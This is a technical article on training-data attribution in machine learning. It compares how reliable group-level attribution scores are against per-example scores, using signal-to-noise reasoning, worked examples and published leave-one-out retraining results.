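# Signal and noise in training-data attribution: group scores compared with single-example scores

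## Attribution scores, groups and the sources of noise

Training-data attribution estimates how training data affected a model's output or behaviour. An attribution method takes a query, which is the test input or measured behaviour to be explained, and gives each training example a score. A large positive score means the example pushed the model towards the output or behaviour, and a large negative score means it pushed the model away. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, trace wrong answers to their sources, and divide credit among data suppliers.

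Attribution scores are noisy. Training the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds produces two models that behave somewhat differently, so their scores differ too. The attribution methods are also approximations, which adds error. But many uses don't need a score for every example. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, mention experimental batches, demographic groups and individual crowdworkers as things one might want to score whole. A score for a set of examples is called a group score, as opposed to a per-example score. Group scores may be more trustworthy, or they may only look that way, and telling which requires being clear about what a score is supposed to measure.

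Suppose a language model is trained on a million web documents from 5,000 sites, and the documents are also sorted into topic clusters. The query is "What causes the tides?", and the measured output is the log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

### Leaving out one document, or one site

Take a single document about the Moon's gravity. Its leave-one-out effect is the model's average output after training on the whole corpus, minus its average output after training on everything except that document. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, write this as a difference between two expectations:

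$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim A(D)}[f(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim A(D \setminus \{z_i\})}[f(\theta)]$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $z_i$ the document, $A$ the training procedure, $\theta$ the parameters that one training run produces, and $f(\theta)$ the measured output. The expectations average over everything random in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which only flips the sign.)

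Averaging over reruns matters because chance differences between single runs can be much larger than a document's effect. Suppose a document about the Moon raises the log-probability of an output by 0.001 on average, while reruns on identical data vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. One run with the document and one without it will then typically differ by about 0.14 by chance, more than a hundred times the document's effect.

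The leave-one-group-out effect has the same form, with a whole group $G$ in place of $z_i$. For the astronomy site, it is the average output with the site in the corpus minus the average output with all of its pages removed. Measuring the effect of every group also requires training fewer models than measuring the effect of every example. Ley and colleagues count $k+1$ models for $k$ groups and $n+1$ for $n$ examples, which for this corpus means 5,001 models instead of 1,000,001, with one seed per model.

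Ley and colleagues argue that single-example effects may be ill-defined, because deleting one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model to a statistically significant degree. This claim seems too strong. The expected results of training with and without the example differ, however slightly, but detecting the difference would take more training runs than anyone can carry out.

A site's effect need not equal the sum of its documents' effects, either. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting one copy of a duplicated example probably changes nothing, even if the copies together matter. If forty pages in the tides cluster repeat the same explanation, each can have a leave-one-out effect near zero, while removing all forty might leave the model unable to give the answer. Additivity, the assumption that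 a group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects, fails here because of training itself, so it would fail even if every effect were measured exactly.

### How the main methods produce scores

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made them practical for modern machine learning. Instead of deleting a document, the method imagines giving it slightly more weight, and uses calculus to work out how the trained parameters would shift. It needs the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the model's error changes with each parameter. It also needs the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how strongly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. For a query measured by log-probability, the estimated leave-one-out effect is

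$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i)$$

where $L(q)$ is the loss on the query and $L(z_i)$ the loss on the document. The score is large when the document and the query pull the parameters in similar directions and the rest of the data offer little resistance. The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, a bowl with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang found a close match with real retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits, where the assumption holds. Neural networks break it.

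TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, credits each training example with the change in the query's loss at the steps that used it. In the idealised version, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training. The practical version approximates each credit as the step size times the dot product of the example's and the query's loss gradients, computed only at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, names that shortcut as a possible source of inaccuracy. In the original tests on handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last checkpoint did, and using more checkpoints improved the match. TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. It describes what happened when a document was used in one training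 run, so forty duplicate pages would each get a share of the credit.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. It multiplies those gradients by a random matrix to reduce them from millions or billions of numbers to thousands, then applies a known formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. Finally, it averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and shrinks the scores so that small ones become zero.

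Datamodels don't use gradients. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on the query, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from zeros and ones marking which examples were present. The regression weights are the scores. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves. Each weight estimates what an example adds to a random half of the data, which can differ from what it adds to all the rest. For instance, one of forty duplicates still appears with about twenty others in a typical half.

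Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of attribution methods score a group by adding up its members' scores. Datamodels do this by design, since their regression has no terms for combinations of examples. For influence functions, it follows from the calculus. Koh and colleagues describe the group version as removing an infinitesimal weight from each member, then extrapolating linearly to removing all of it, and the slope for a group is the sum of its members' slopes. The extrapolation is longer for a big site than for one document in a million.

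The sum is the natural estimate of what removing a site would do, but a site with 3,000 pages can top a ranking by sums merely because it is large. The mean score, which is the sum divided by the number of members, is fairer for comparing the typical page of one site with that of another.

### Four sources of variation

Suppose an engineer trains a model and scores the corpus, then repeats both steps and finds that the Moon document has dropped from 12th place to 4,000th. Or suppose the scores hold steady, but removing the top-ranked site and retraining does not change the answer about tides. Several different faults could produce results like these.

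Seed noise in the retrained models makes the ground truth less precise. When the engineer removes the astronomy site and retrains, part of the change in output comes from the missing pages and part from a new initialisation and data order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of a retrained model as its expected output for that training subset plus a zero-mean noise term. Averaging over more runs shrinks the noise term but requires more training.

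The scores also depend on the random seed used to train the model. Influence functions take their gradients from one trained network, and a different seed would have produced a different network and different scores, even if the scores were computed exactly. Park and colleagues remark that the training data cannot, by definition, explain differences caused by the seed. The usual remedy is an attribution ensemble, which averages the scores over several independently trained models. Whether this variation counts as noise depends on the purpose. It is noise for Ilyas and colleagues, who set out to explain the whole distribution of models that a training procedure can produce. Someone investigating one deployed model might want the scores to reflect that model's peculiarities.

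Some randomness, called random estimator error, remains even if the engineer runs the scoring code twice on the same model. TRAK draws a new random matrix each time. The fast procedure that Koh and Liang use for influence functions estimates the curvature from one randomly drawn training example per iteration, then averages several repeats. On handwritten digits, ten repeats of 5,000 iterations gave accurate scores. A single repeat gave noisier scores but still found the most influential examples. More repeats take computing time but no new training, so reducing this error takes comparatively little compute.

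Systematic estimator error is the same on Monday and Friday, so no amount of repetition reveals it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Influence functions describe a small move away from the trained parameters, whereas retraining starts afresh from random ones.
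- A damping term, which makes the Hessian invertible, also holds the new parameters close to the old.
- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so some of the change on retraining reflects further training and not the missing example.
- The method replaces a curve by a straight line.
- The software solves a large system of equations only approximately.

The fresh start, the damping and the early stopping accounted for most of the gap in all the models they examined. The errors from the linear approximation and the solver were at least ten times smaller for most of the neural networks. They conclude that influence functions are good estimates of something else, roughly how the present model would adjust to losing the example while keeping its other predictions much as they were. This is a fair defence of the method, but the difference is still an error for an engineer who wants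 to know what a model trained without the astronomy site would do.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that influence functions also ignore when an example appeared in training, which matters for models that go through several training stages. This omission is a systematic error. Datamodels have one too, since the true relation between data and output may not be linear.

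### The linear datamodeling score

Measuring every leave-one-out effect is infeasible for large models, so researchers mostly check scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. The LDS measures how well summed scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data.

Suppose a corpus has four documents, A, B, C and D, and a method gives them scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1 for the tides query. The tester draws four subsets of two documents each and adds up the scores in each subset. The tester then trains several models on each subset with different seeds and averages their outputs on the query. Finally, the tester ranks the subsets once by total score and once by average output.

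| Training subset | Summed scores | Rank | Average output after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | −1.2 | 2 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | −1.0 | 1 |
| B, D | 0 | 3 | −1.9 | 3 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −2.3 | 4 |

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks. With $m$ subsets and rank differences $d_j$, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_j^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, which here is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. A value of 1 would mean that the sums put the subsets in the right order, and a value near 0 would mean that they were useless for ranking them. If the tester had trained only one model per subset, and an unlucky seed had given B and D an output of −2.4, the LDS would have fallen to 0.6 even though the scores were unchanged.

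In their evaluation, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, trained five models on each, and averaged the result over 2,000 queries. This tests per-example scores only through their sums over half the data, and the examples with large effects dominate those sums. A random half also mixes pages from every site and topic, so a good linear datamodeling score (LDS) doesn't directly show how well the method predicts the effect of removing one coherent site.

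### Stability, agreement with retraining and agreement between methods

Rank stability is the rank correlation between scores from different training runs. High stability does not imply accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a method that scored every document by its length would be perfectly stable but would not explain the model's behavior.

In a less artificial case, *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic classification tasks and scored the tasks with four methods. One method ranked tasks by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the test data. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.70 across repetitions. When the researchers removed its top tenth of tasks and retrained, the model did marginally better than before, and better than after random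 removals. The differences are a few thousandths on the accuracy measure, with only four random removals for comparison, so they don't show that the method picks out bad tasks, but they also give no sign that its fairly stable ranking found tasks that mattered.

If every run of a method came close to the true average effects, the runs would have to resemble each other. Stability is therefore necessary for reliable accuracy but far from sufficient. Agreement with retraining has to be measured separately, either with the LDS or by removing chosen examples and groups.

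Agreement between methods can be measured without further retraining, but it is not a reliable guide to how well either method predicts the results of retraining. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that TRAK scores from 100 models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with datamodel scores, counting only training images with nonzero datamodel weights. The correlation was 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. Yet TRAK can match datamodels on the LDS, so two methods can predict retraining about equally well and still rank individual images quite differently. Methods can also agree because they make the same errors, which may well happen when they are closely related. Ley and colleagues show that TracIn is equivalent to influence functions with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix and summed over checkpoints, and that TRAK is an averaged influence function with a different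 substitute for the Hessian.

Scoring clusters or sites instead of documents could affect each of these properties differently. Bouadi and colleagues give a reason to expect better stability. When examples are interchangeable, two runs may rely on different ones while learning much the same thing. The seventh of the forty duplicate pages might score high in one run and the thirty-first in the next, while the cluster's total hardly changes. Random errors that are independent across documents also tend to cancel in a sum. But scores from a single model may be wrong in the same direction for all the pages of a site, and these shared errors add up instead of cancelling. Grouping also averages away real differences between documents, and groups that barely differ are hard to rank even when errors are small. It is still an open question which of the three properties improves with group scores,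 by how much, and whether the gain comes from less noise or from larger real differences between the things compared.

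## Theory: when aggregation raises signal relative to noise

Averaging scores within groups shrinks both random errors and real differences between documents, and elementary statistics shows which shrinks faster. The argument is derived from textbook formulas, not experiments, and its worked example uses made-up numbers.

### Two runs of the same method

Write the score of document $i$ in run $a$ as a true effect plus noise:

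$$s_i^{(a)} = t_i + e_i^{(a)}$$

Here $t_i$ is the document's average effect on the query, and $e_i^{(a)}$ is the error in that run, including seed noise and random estimator error. Suppose for now that the errors average to zero over many runs, are unrelated to the true effects, and are independent from one run to the next. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance of the true effects across documents and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the errors.

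Two runs share the true effects but not the errors. The covariance between their scores is therefore $\sigma_t^2$, while the variance of the scores in each run is $\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the expected correlation between runs:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda = \sigma_e^2/\sigma_t^2$ is the noise-to-signal ratio. People who study educational tests call $\rho$ the reliability of a score.

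Suppose the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4. The reliability is then 1/5, or 0.20, so a document's position in one run is a poor predictor of its position in the next. A noise-to-signal variance ratio of 4 is plausible. Vary and colleagues measured a median of 3.43 for image classifiers retrained on random halves of CIFAR-10, though only 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. The ratio could be much higher for single examples than for these random halves.

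Rank stability uses ranks instead of raw scores, but this makes little difference here. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to a rank correlation of $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$, so 0.20 becomes 0.19.

Reliability also limits accuracy. When all the error is random, the scores from one run correlate with the true effects at $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.45 here. This is higher than the reliability, $\rho = 0.20$, because the true effects contain no noise.

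### The mean of a group

Now take $m$ quantities that each have variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum consists of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-r}{m} + r\right)$$

The textbook chapter *Random Forests* uses this formula to explain why averaging more decision trees eventually stops helping. As $m$ grows, $(1-r)/m$ approaches zero and $r$ remains.

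For group scores, the formula applies to the true effects and to the errors separately. Let $r_t$ be the correlation between the true effects of two documents in the same group, and $r_e$ the correlation between their errors in the same run. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they pool the activity of many cells, and *Neural population coding* distinguishes "signal correlations" from "noise correlations" in much this way. Putting both into the reliability formula and simplifying gives the noise-to-signal ratio of the group means:

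$$\lambda_G = \lambda \cdot \frac{1+(m-1)\,r_e}{1+(m-1)\,r_t}$$

The fraction is below 1 exactly when $r_t$ is greater than $r_e$. Grouping therefore helps only when the documents in a group are more alike in their true effects than in their errors.

This example uses groups of 100 documents, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4 as before. If the signal correlation is 0.10 and the noise correlation is 0.01, averaging cuts the signal variance to 0.109 and the noise variance to 0.080, so reliability rises from 0.20 to 0.58. If the two correlations are equal, signal and noise shrink by the same factor and reliability stays at 0.20. If the signal correlation is 0.05 and the noise correlation is 0.20, the signal variance falls to 0.060 but the noise variance falls only to 0.832, so reliability drops to 0.07. The group scores are then less stable than the per-example scores, although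 their errors are smaller.

| Signal correlation | Noise correlation | 1 document | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| equal to noise | equal to signal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Even in the favourable case, reliability never exceeds 0.71, however large the groups are. This limit depends only on $\lambda r_e / r_t$, so increasing group size cannot compensate for grouping unrelated examples.

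Unlike grouping, an attribution ensemble helps whatever the correlations are, because using $E$ models divides the noise variance by $E$ without changing the true effects. In the favourable example, grouping raises reliability about as much as an ensemble of five or six models would for single documents. Combining the two, with five models and groups of 100, would give a reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for five models and single documents.

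### Why random groups gain nothing

If an engineer sorts documents into groups at random, members of a group are no more alike than any other documents, so both correlations are essentially zero. With 100 documents per group, the standard deviation of the errors falls from 2 to 0.2 and that of the true effects falls from 1 to 0.1, so the groups are just as hard to rank as the documents were.

Readers who look only at error bars can easily miss this. *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores* (Brennan, 1993) makes the same point about educational testing, where people often assume that a test too unreliable for judging individuals is still good enough for judging groups. It shows that group scores are, roughly, less reliable than individual scores whenever differences between groups account for a smaller share of the true variance than of the error variance.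 Those shares are the correlations $r_t$ and $r_e$.

Brennan's examples are useful because they come from real data. Pupils correspond to documents, schools to sites, and a new set of test questions to a new training run. The variance components Brennan lists can also be used to calculate reliability when the same pupils answer new questions, which is the closest parallel to scoring a fixed corpus with new seeds.

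| Data | Groups' share of true variance | Groups' share of error variance | Individuals | Groups, same people | Groups, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test, about 145 pupils per school | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Science tasks, assuming 20 pupils per school | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Ratings of physics teachers, assuming 20 students per class | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

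On the mathematics test, schools account for only 5% of the true variance in pupils' scores but a smaller share of the error, so school means are more reliable than individual pupils' scores. For the teacher ratings, the two shares are almost identical, so averaging by school does not improve reliability.

The last column is lower because it also treats the people as a sample, and a class may happen to have unusually generous students this year. In attribution, the choice of pages becomes another source of noise if the engineer wants to draw conclusions about the astronomy site in general. An example is deciding whether to license the pages it will publish next year. The "same people" column is the relevant one for explaining a model trained on a fixed corpus.

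### When errors are shared

The noise reduction from averaging therefore depends on how correlated the errors are within a group, and even small correlations can matter a lot. If the errors have pairwise correlation $r_e$, a mean of $m$ equally noisy scores has the same error as a mean of $m/(1+(m-1)r_e)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01, averaging over 100 documents reduces noise only as much as averaging over about 50 independent documents, and averaging over a site's 3,000 pages only as much as averaging over about 97.

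Genetics researchers face this problem when they test whole sets of genes. In one dataset analysed in *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, 1,538 gene transcripts had an estimated average correlation of 0.185, so they carried as much information as 5.4 independent ones. The problem also affects language model benchmarks. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked whether a benchmark had enough questions to separate neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking. Treating all questions as independent left four of the nine pairs unresolved, while allowing for similar results within a subject left six unresolved.

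There is a specific reason to expect shared errors in attribution. As Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, note, many methods use some form of inner product between the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. Write the query's gradient in a particular run as $q + \delta$, where $\delta$ is an error, and keep the document's gradient $g_i$ fixed for simplicity. The score is

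$$(q+\delta)\cdot g_i = q\cdot g_i + \delta\cdot g_i$$

The same $\delta$ enters every score in the run. Two pages about tides probably have similar gradients, which give them similar errors $\delta\cdot g_i$ but also similar true effects. If $\delta$ points in no special direction, the signal and noise correlations may be about equal, and grouping would not reduce this part of the error relative to the signal. Grouping helps to the extent that the groups differ more along $q$ than along $\delta$. That could well happen when the groups are topics and the query is about one of them, but it isn't guaranteed.

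The fast version of influence functions that Koh and Liang used has this property because it estimates the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient once, then reuses the result for every training example. A poor estimate therefore affects all the scores together.

Other errors are much easier to average away. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits and changed only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of them got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. If changes in order mostly move credit between similar examples, as in the substitution that Bouadi and colleagues describe, the errors within a group are negatively correlated. In the extreme case, where the total credit of the forty duplicate pages never changes, their noise correlation is −1/39,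 the lowest value possible for forty documents, and the error in the group mean is zero.

The result could reverse if the training software reads all of a site's pages in one block. The whole site would then come early in some runs and late in others, so its pages would gain or lose credit together.

### Errors common to every group

Some shared errors don't change how groups rank. If every document's score is 0.5 too high in one run, every group mean is also 0.5 too high. Multiplying all the scores in a run by a positive factor also preserves the ranking. When the aim is to rank groups, $r_e$ should leave out offsets common to the whole corpus and count only errors that members of a group share with each other more than with everyone else. An offset does matter when the aim is to determine whether a site's effect is positive or negative.

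Sums need more care than means when groups differ in size. If all groups have the same size, the sum is the mean multiplied by a constant, so the two are equally reliable. With unequal sizes, an offset of 0.5 in every page's score adds 50 to the sum for a site with 100 pages and 1,500 to the sum for a site with 3,000 pages, which can change the order of the sites.

Unequal group sizes can also make sums look misleadingly stable. Suppose half of the groups contain 50 documents and half contain 150, all chosen at random, and the average document has a true effect of 0.2. With the same signal and noise variances as before, and no offset, the group sums have a reliability of 0.33 instead of 0.20. The entire increase comes from differences in group size, which stay the same from run to run. This isn't an error, since removing more documents may really have a larger effect, but it doesn't show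 whether the method can tell good sources from bad ones. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the stability comes from size.

### Positive and negative effects cancel

A site may have fifty pages that help the model answer the tides question and fifty that hurt equally. Its mean effect is zero, even though the individual pages have influence. Zero could still be the correct estimate of what would change without the site, at least if the pages' effects are additive. Random groups are very likely to contain such mixtures. In tests by Ley and colleagues, even the most important random groups had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative scores.

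In the favourable example, the variance of the group means is 0.109, compared with 1 for the documents. About 89% of the variance in true effects is therefore between documents in the same group, and the group score doesn't capture it. The group score is more reliable, but it is a worse guide to a single document's effect than that document's own noisy score. Its correlation with the documents' true effects is 0.25, compared with 0.45 for their own scores. Combining the two with the best possible weights raises the correlation only to 0.48.

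Using a statistic other than the mean might avoid cancellation. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on attribution for image generators, compares four ways of turning per-example scores into group scores: the mean, the median, the maximum, and the mean of the ten largest scores. The mean and the top-ten mean worked best. The maximum and the median did worse, with 62.5% and 65.5% agreement on the top group, respectively.

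The poor result for the largest score is expected with noisy data. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the largest error averages about 5 among 100 documents and about 6.5 among 1,000. A big site could therefore rank first without containing any useful pages. Averaging the ten largest scores reduces this problem but still favours documents whose scores are too high by chance. It also doesn't measure the effect of removing the site, because removal would take out the harmful pages along with the helpful ones.

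### Systematic error survives both kinds of averaging

The errors discussed so far average to zero over runs. If a method consistently overrates long pages, averaging over more seeds will not remove the error, and neither will averaging over the pages of a site that publishes mostly long ones. Some errors that persist across runs vary haphazardly from page to page. Averaging over pages partly cancels these, but it also partly cancels the real differences between pages. *Random Forests* makes the corresponding point that an average of decision trees has the same bias as a single tree, so averaging can only reduce variance.

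Systematic error also makes reliability a poor guide to accuracy, because it repeats from run to run and so counts as signal in the correlation between runs. Suppose the favourable example also has a systematic error with variance 1, which is unrelated to the true effects but has a correlation of 0.5 within groups.

| | Correlation between two runs | Correlation of one run with true effects | Correlation with true effects after unlimited seeds |
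|---|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Groups of 100 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Grouping raises the correlation between runs from 0.33 to 0.89, which makes the scores look far more trustworthy, but their accuracy falls slightly. With unlimited seeds, the group scores are clearly worse than the per-example scores, because grouping removes most of the real differences but keeps half of the systematic error. These numbers were chosen to be unfavorable to grouping, and group scores would do better if the systematic error were less correlated within groups.

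Non-additivity is also a systematic error. For the forty duplicate pages, the sum of the leave-one-out scores would differ from the group's actual effect even if every score were exact.

### Removing a group is different from averaging its scores

Retraining without the group avoids this problem. The retrained model also contains only one draw of seed noise, whether the group has one member or a thousand, while a group score built from per-example scores contains $m$ errors, which may or may not cancel.

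The Moon document's effect of 0.001 was far smaller than the chance difference of about 0.14 between two runs. Removing 100 documents that each have an effect of 0.001 would have a total effect of 0.1 if their effects add up. The chance difference would still be about 0.14, so the ratio of signal to noise would be a hundred times higher.

Even random grouping makes retraining effects easier to detect, though it doesn't make averaged attribution scores more reliable. Suppose the documents' effects are equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The effects in a random group of 100 partly cancel, but the group's typical effect is still 0.01, ten times that of one document. In groups of the same size with a signal correlation of 0.10, the typical effect would be 0.033. Larger and clearer effects after removing whole sites therefore aren't enough alone to show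 that the sites are meaningful units.

Part of the seed noise also cancels when the goal is to rank groups. If the experimenter compares every retrained model with the same full-data model, the full-data model's seed shifts all the estimated effects equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Using the same set of seeds for every removal may cancel more of the noise, but only the part that affects all the retrained models equally. Vary and colleagues shared seeds across training subsets in their GPT-2 experiments, and note that part of a seed's effect can vary with the subset.

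Panda and colleagues build this comparison into their definition of influence. They ask how easily one could tell from a model's output whether its training data included a given set of examples, which can be any size. If the outputs with and without the set follow bell curves of equal width, the answer depends only on $\mu$, the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation between runs.

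They also point out that an average effect can hide differences between runs. Removing one example might raise accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but someone who trains once should prefer to remove the first example for its dependable effect, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best would prefer the rare large gain. Panda and colleagues argue that this ambiguity disappears in ordinary neural network training because it consists of many small steps whose combined effect approaches a bell curve.

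With a standard deviation of 0.1 between reruns, the Moon document has a $\mu$ of 0.01, and the set of 100 similar documents has a $\mu$ of 1. A set of 300 would have a $\mu$ of 3 if the effects kept adding up. Suppose a tester sees the output of one retrained model, knows both bell curves, and accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. The tester would detect the removal of the 300 documents 91% of the time, the 100 documents 26% of the time, and the Moon document alone 5.1% of the time, which is barely more than the false alarm rate.

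## Retraining without a single example, repeated over seeds

The number of training runs needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of $\mu$, the effect divided by the standard deviation between runs. For an 80% chance of detection in a two-sided test with a false alarm rate of 5%, a tester needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\mu^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\mu^2}$$

runs with the example and as many without it. The set of 100 similar documents, with a $\mu$ of 1, would need about 16 runs on each side. The Moon document, with a $\mu$ of 0.01, would need about 157,000. These values of $\mu$ are invented, but several teams have retrained small networks often enough to show how real single-example effects compare with seed noise.

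### Leave-one-out effects from different seeds

Researchers had long used leave-one-out retraining as the gold standard for checking faster attribution methods. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) tested whether it was itself stable. They trained a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 1,000 training images, and did the same for the letters A and B using about 800. For each of 200 test images, they measured the leave-one-out effect of every training image, starting the runs with and without that training image from the same initial parameters. Then they repeated the measurements with different initial parameters and correlated the results.

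The effects of removing a single example hardly correlated between runs. The average rank correlation between two initialisations was 0.037 for digits and 0.004 for letters. The most influential tenth of the digit images in one run shared 19% of its members with the most influential tenth in another, compared with 10% expected by chance. Changing only the order of the training data gave rank correlations of 0.046 for digits and 0.005 for letters.

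K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard for neural networks. They argued in part that removing an example changes every later state of the model, so the difference in the final loss includes much more than the example's own contribution. But someone asking what would happen without the example wants those knock-on effects included. The low correlations show only that one run measures the average effect badly.

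Their own remedy was to average. They computed the mean effect over 20 models, did the same with 20 other models, and compared the two sets of means:

| Leave-one-out effects compared | Digits, ordinary correlation | Digits, rank correlation | Letters, ordinary correlation | Letters, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with another | 0.238 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Mean of 20 with mean of 20 others | 0.595 | 0.130 | 0.007 | −0.009 |

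If a single run has a noise-to-signal ratio of $\lambda$, the expected correlation between two averages of $K$ runs is $1/(1+\lambda/K)$. A correlation of 0.595 with 20 runs implies a $\lambda$ of about 14. This estimate is rough, since the single-model correlation of 0.238 would imply about 3. The rank correlation stayed much lower, which suggests that a few digit images with large effects account for most of the repeatable signal and that the order of the rest is nearly random. For the letters, averaging 20 runs recovered no signal. The effects could be exactly zero, or they could be real with a $\lambda$ of a thousand or more.

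### Testing every pair of images

Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should look at the variance as well as the average. They made their datasets small enough to test every pair of training and test images. One had 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 900 test images, or 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 training photographs from CIFAR-10 and 500 test photographs, or 250,000 pairs.

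Nguyen and colleagues trained ten networks on each training set, with and without a given image, and treated the last five checkpoints of each network as samples, giving 50 models per training set. They removed an image by setting its weight in the loss to zero. They then used a t-test for each pair to check whether the average leave-one-out effect differed from zero. When initialisation varied, the p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. They concluded that noise usually dominates the effect of a single example.

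They also varied the source of randomness and the network:

| Network | What varied between runs | Mean p-value, digits | Mean p-value, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Two-layer convolutional | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.487 or 0.623 |
| Three-layer convolutional | Initialisation | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer | Batch order | 0.786 | 0.777 |

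Initialisation seems to matter more than batch order. The difference is large for the digits but uncertain for the photographs, because the paper gives two different values for the same batch-order experiment.

The evidence on model size is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues compare the three networks as if only batch order varied, and on that basis the mean p-value for digits rises from 0.025 to 0.370 to 0.786. However, their complete list of experiments labels the three-layer results as coming from varying initialisation. If that list is right, the three-layer network should be compared with the two-layer network under varying initialisation. The two-layer and three-layer means are then 0.331 and 0.370 for digits, and 0.692 and 0.687 for photographs, so the extra layer made almost no difference. The transformer's results are much noisier, but it differs from the other networks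 in more than size. It had already been trained on other images, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, slightly fewer than the three-layer network has. It also classified 89% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 36% for the two-layer network.

The mean p-value showed no clear trend as the dataset grew. With digits, it was 0.058 for 30 training images, 0.714 for 90, and 0.331 for 150. With 100 to 600 photographs, it stayed between 0.54 and 0.69. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger datasets at first add noise by allowing more varied batches, but that later every effect becomes so small that the variation shrinks too. When they trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits and checked 1,000 pairs, the mean p-value was 0.761.

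Some pairs had low p-values in every experiment with a convolutional network, and more did when the initialisation was fixed. With the transformer, almost none did. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods only on these low-noise pairs. This is sensible if the tester chooses the pairs with one set of seeds and measures their effects with another. Otherwise many pairs will qualify by chance, since even with no real effects an exact test would put about 6,750 of the 135,000 digit pairs below 0.05. The selected effects would also look larger than they are.

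### What a mean p-value leaves out

A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the effect. Suppose removing an image shifts the loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. With 50 independent models on each side, the typical p-value would be about 0.6. With 5,000 on each side, it would be less than one in a million, though the signal-to-noise ratio would be unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues found that p-values fell as they included more checkpoints. A mean p-value of 0.33 could also hide a wide spread, with a third of the pairs having p-values near 1 and the rest having clear effects.

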